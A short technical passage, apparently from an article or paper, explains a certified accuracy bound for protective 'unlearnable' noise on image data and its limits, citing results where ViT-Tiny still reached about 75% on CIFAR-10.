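where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose the owner wants 90% confidence and allows a shift of one standard deviation, so that $q=0.9$ and $\eta=\sigma$. Then $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)\approx1.28$ and $\Phi(2.28)\approx0.989$. The bound is the accuracy that 98.9% of the sampled networks do not exceed. For a shift of three standard deviations, it is the accuracy that all but about one in 100,000 do not exceed, which takes an enormous number of samples to estimate.

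The guarantee covers only a small region around one set of parameters. It doesn't cover a victim whose training ends somewhere else, and the theorem doesn't ensure that training will end inside the region. Zhang and colleagues warn that the certified figure can be far below the accuracy a victim can reach.

In their own tests, for example, noise designed to lower this certified bound held ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 to 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, as intended. But ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, scored about 75% with the same noise, compared with 77.57% on clean images.
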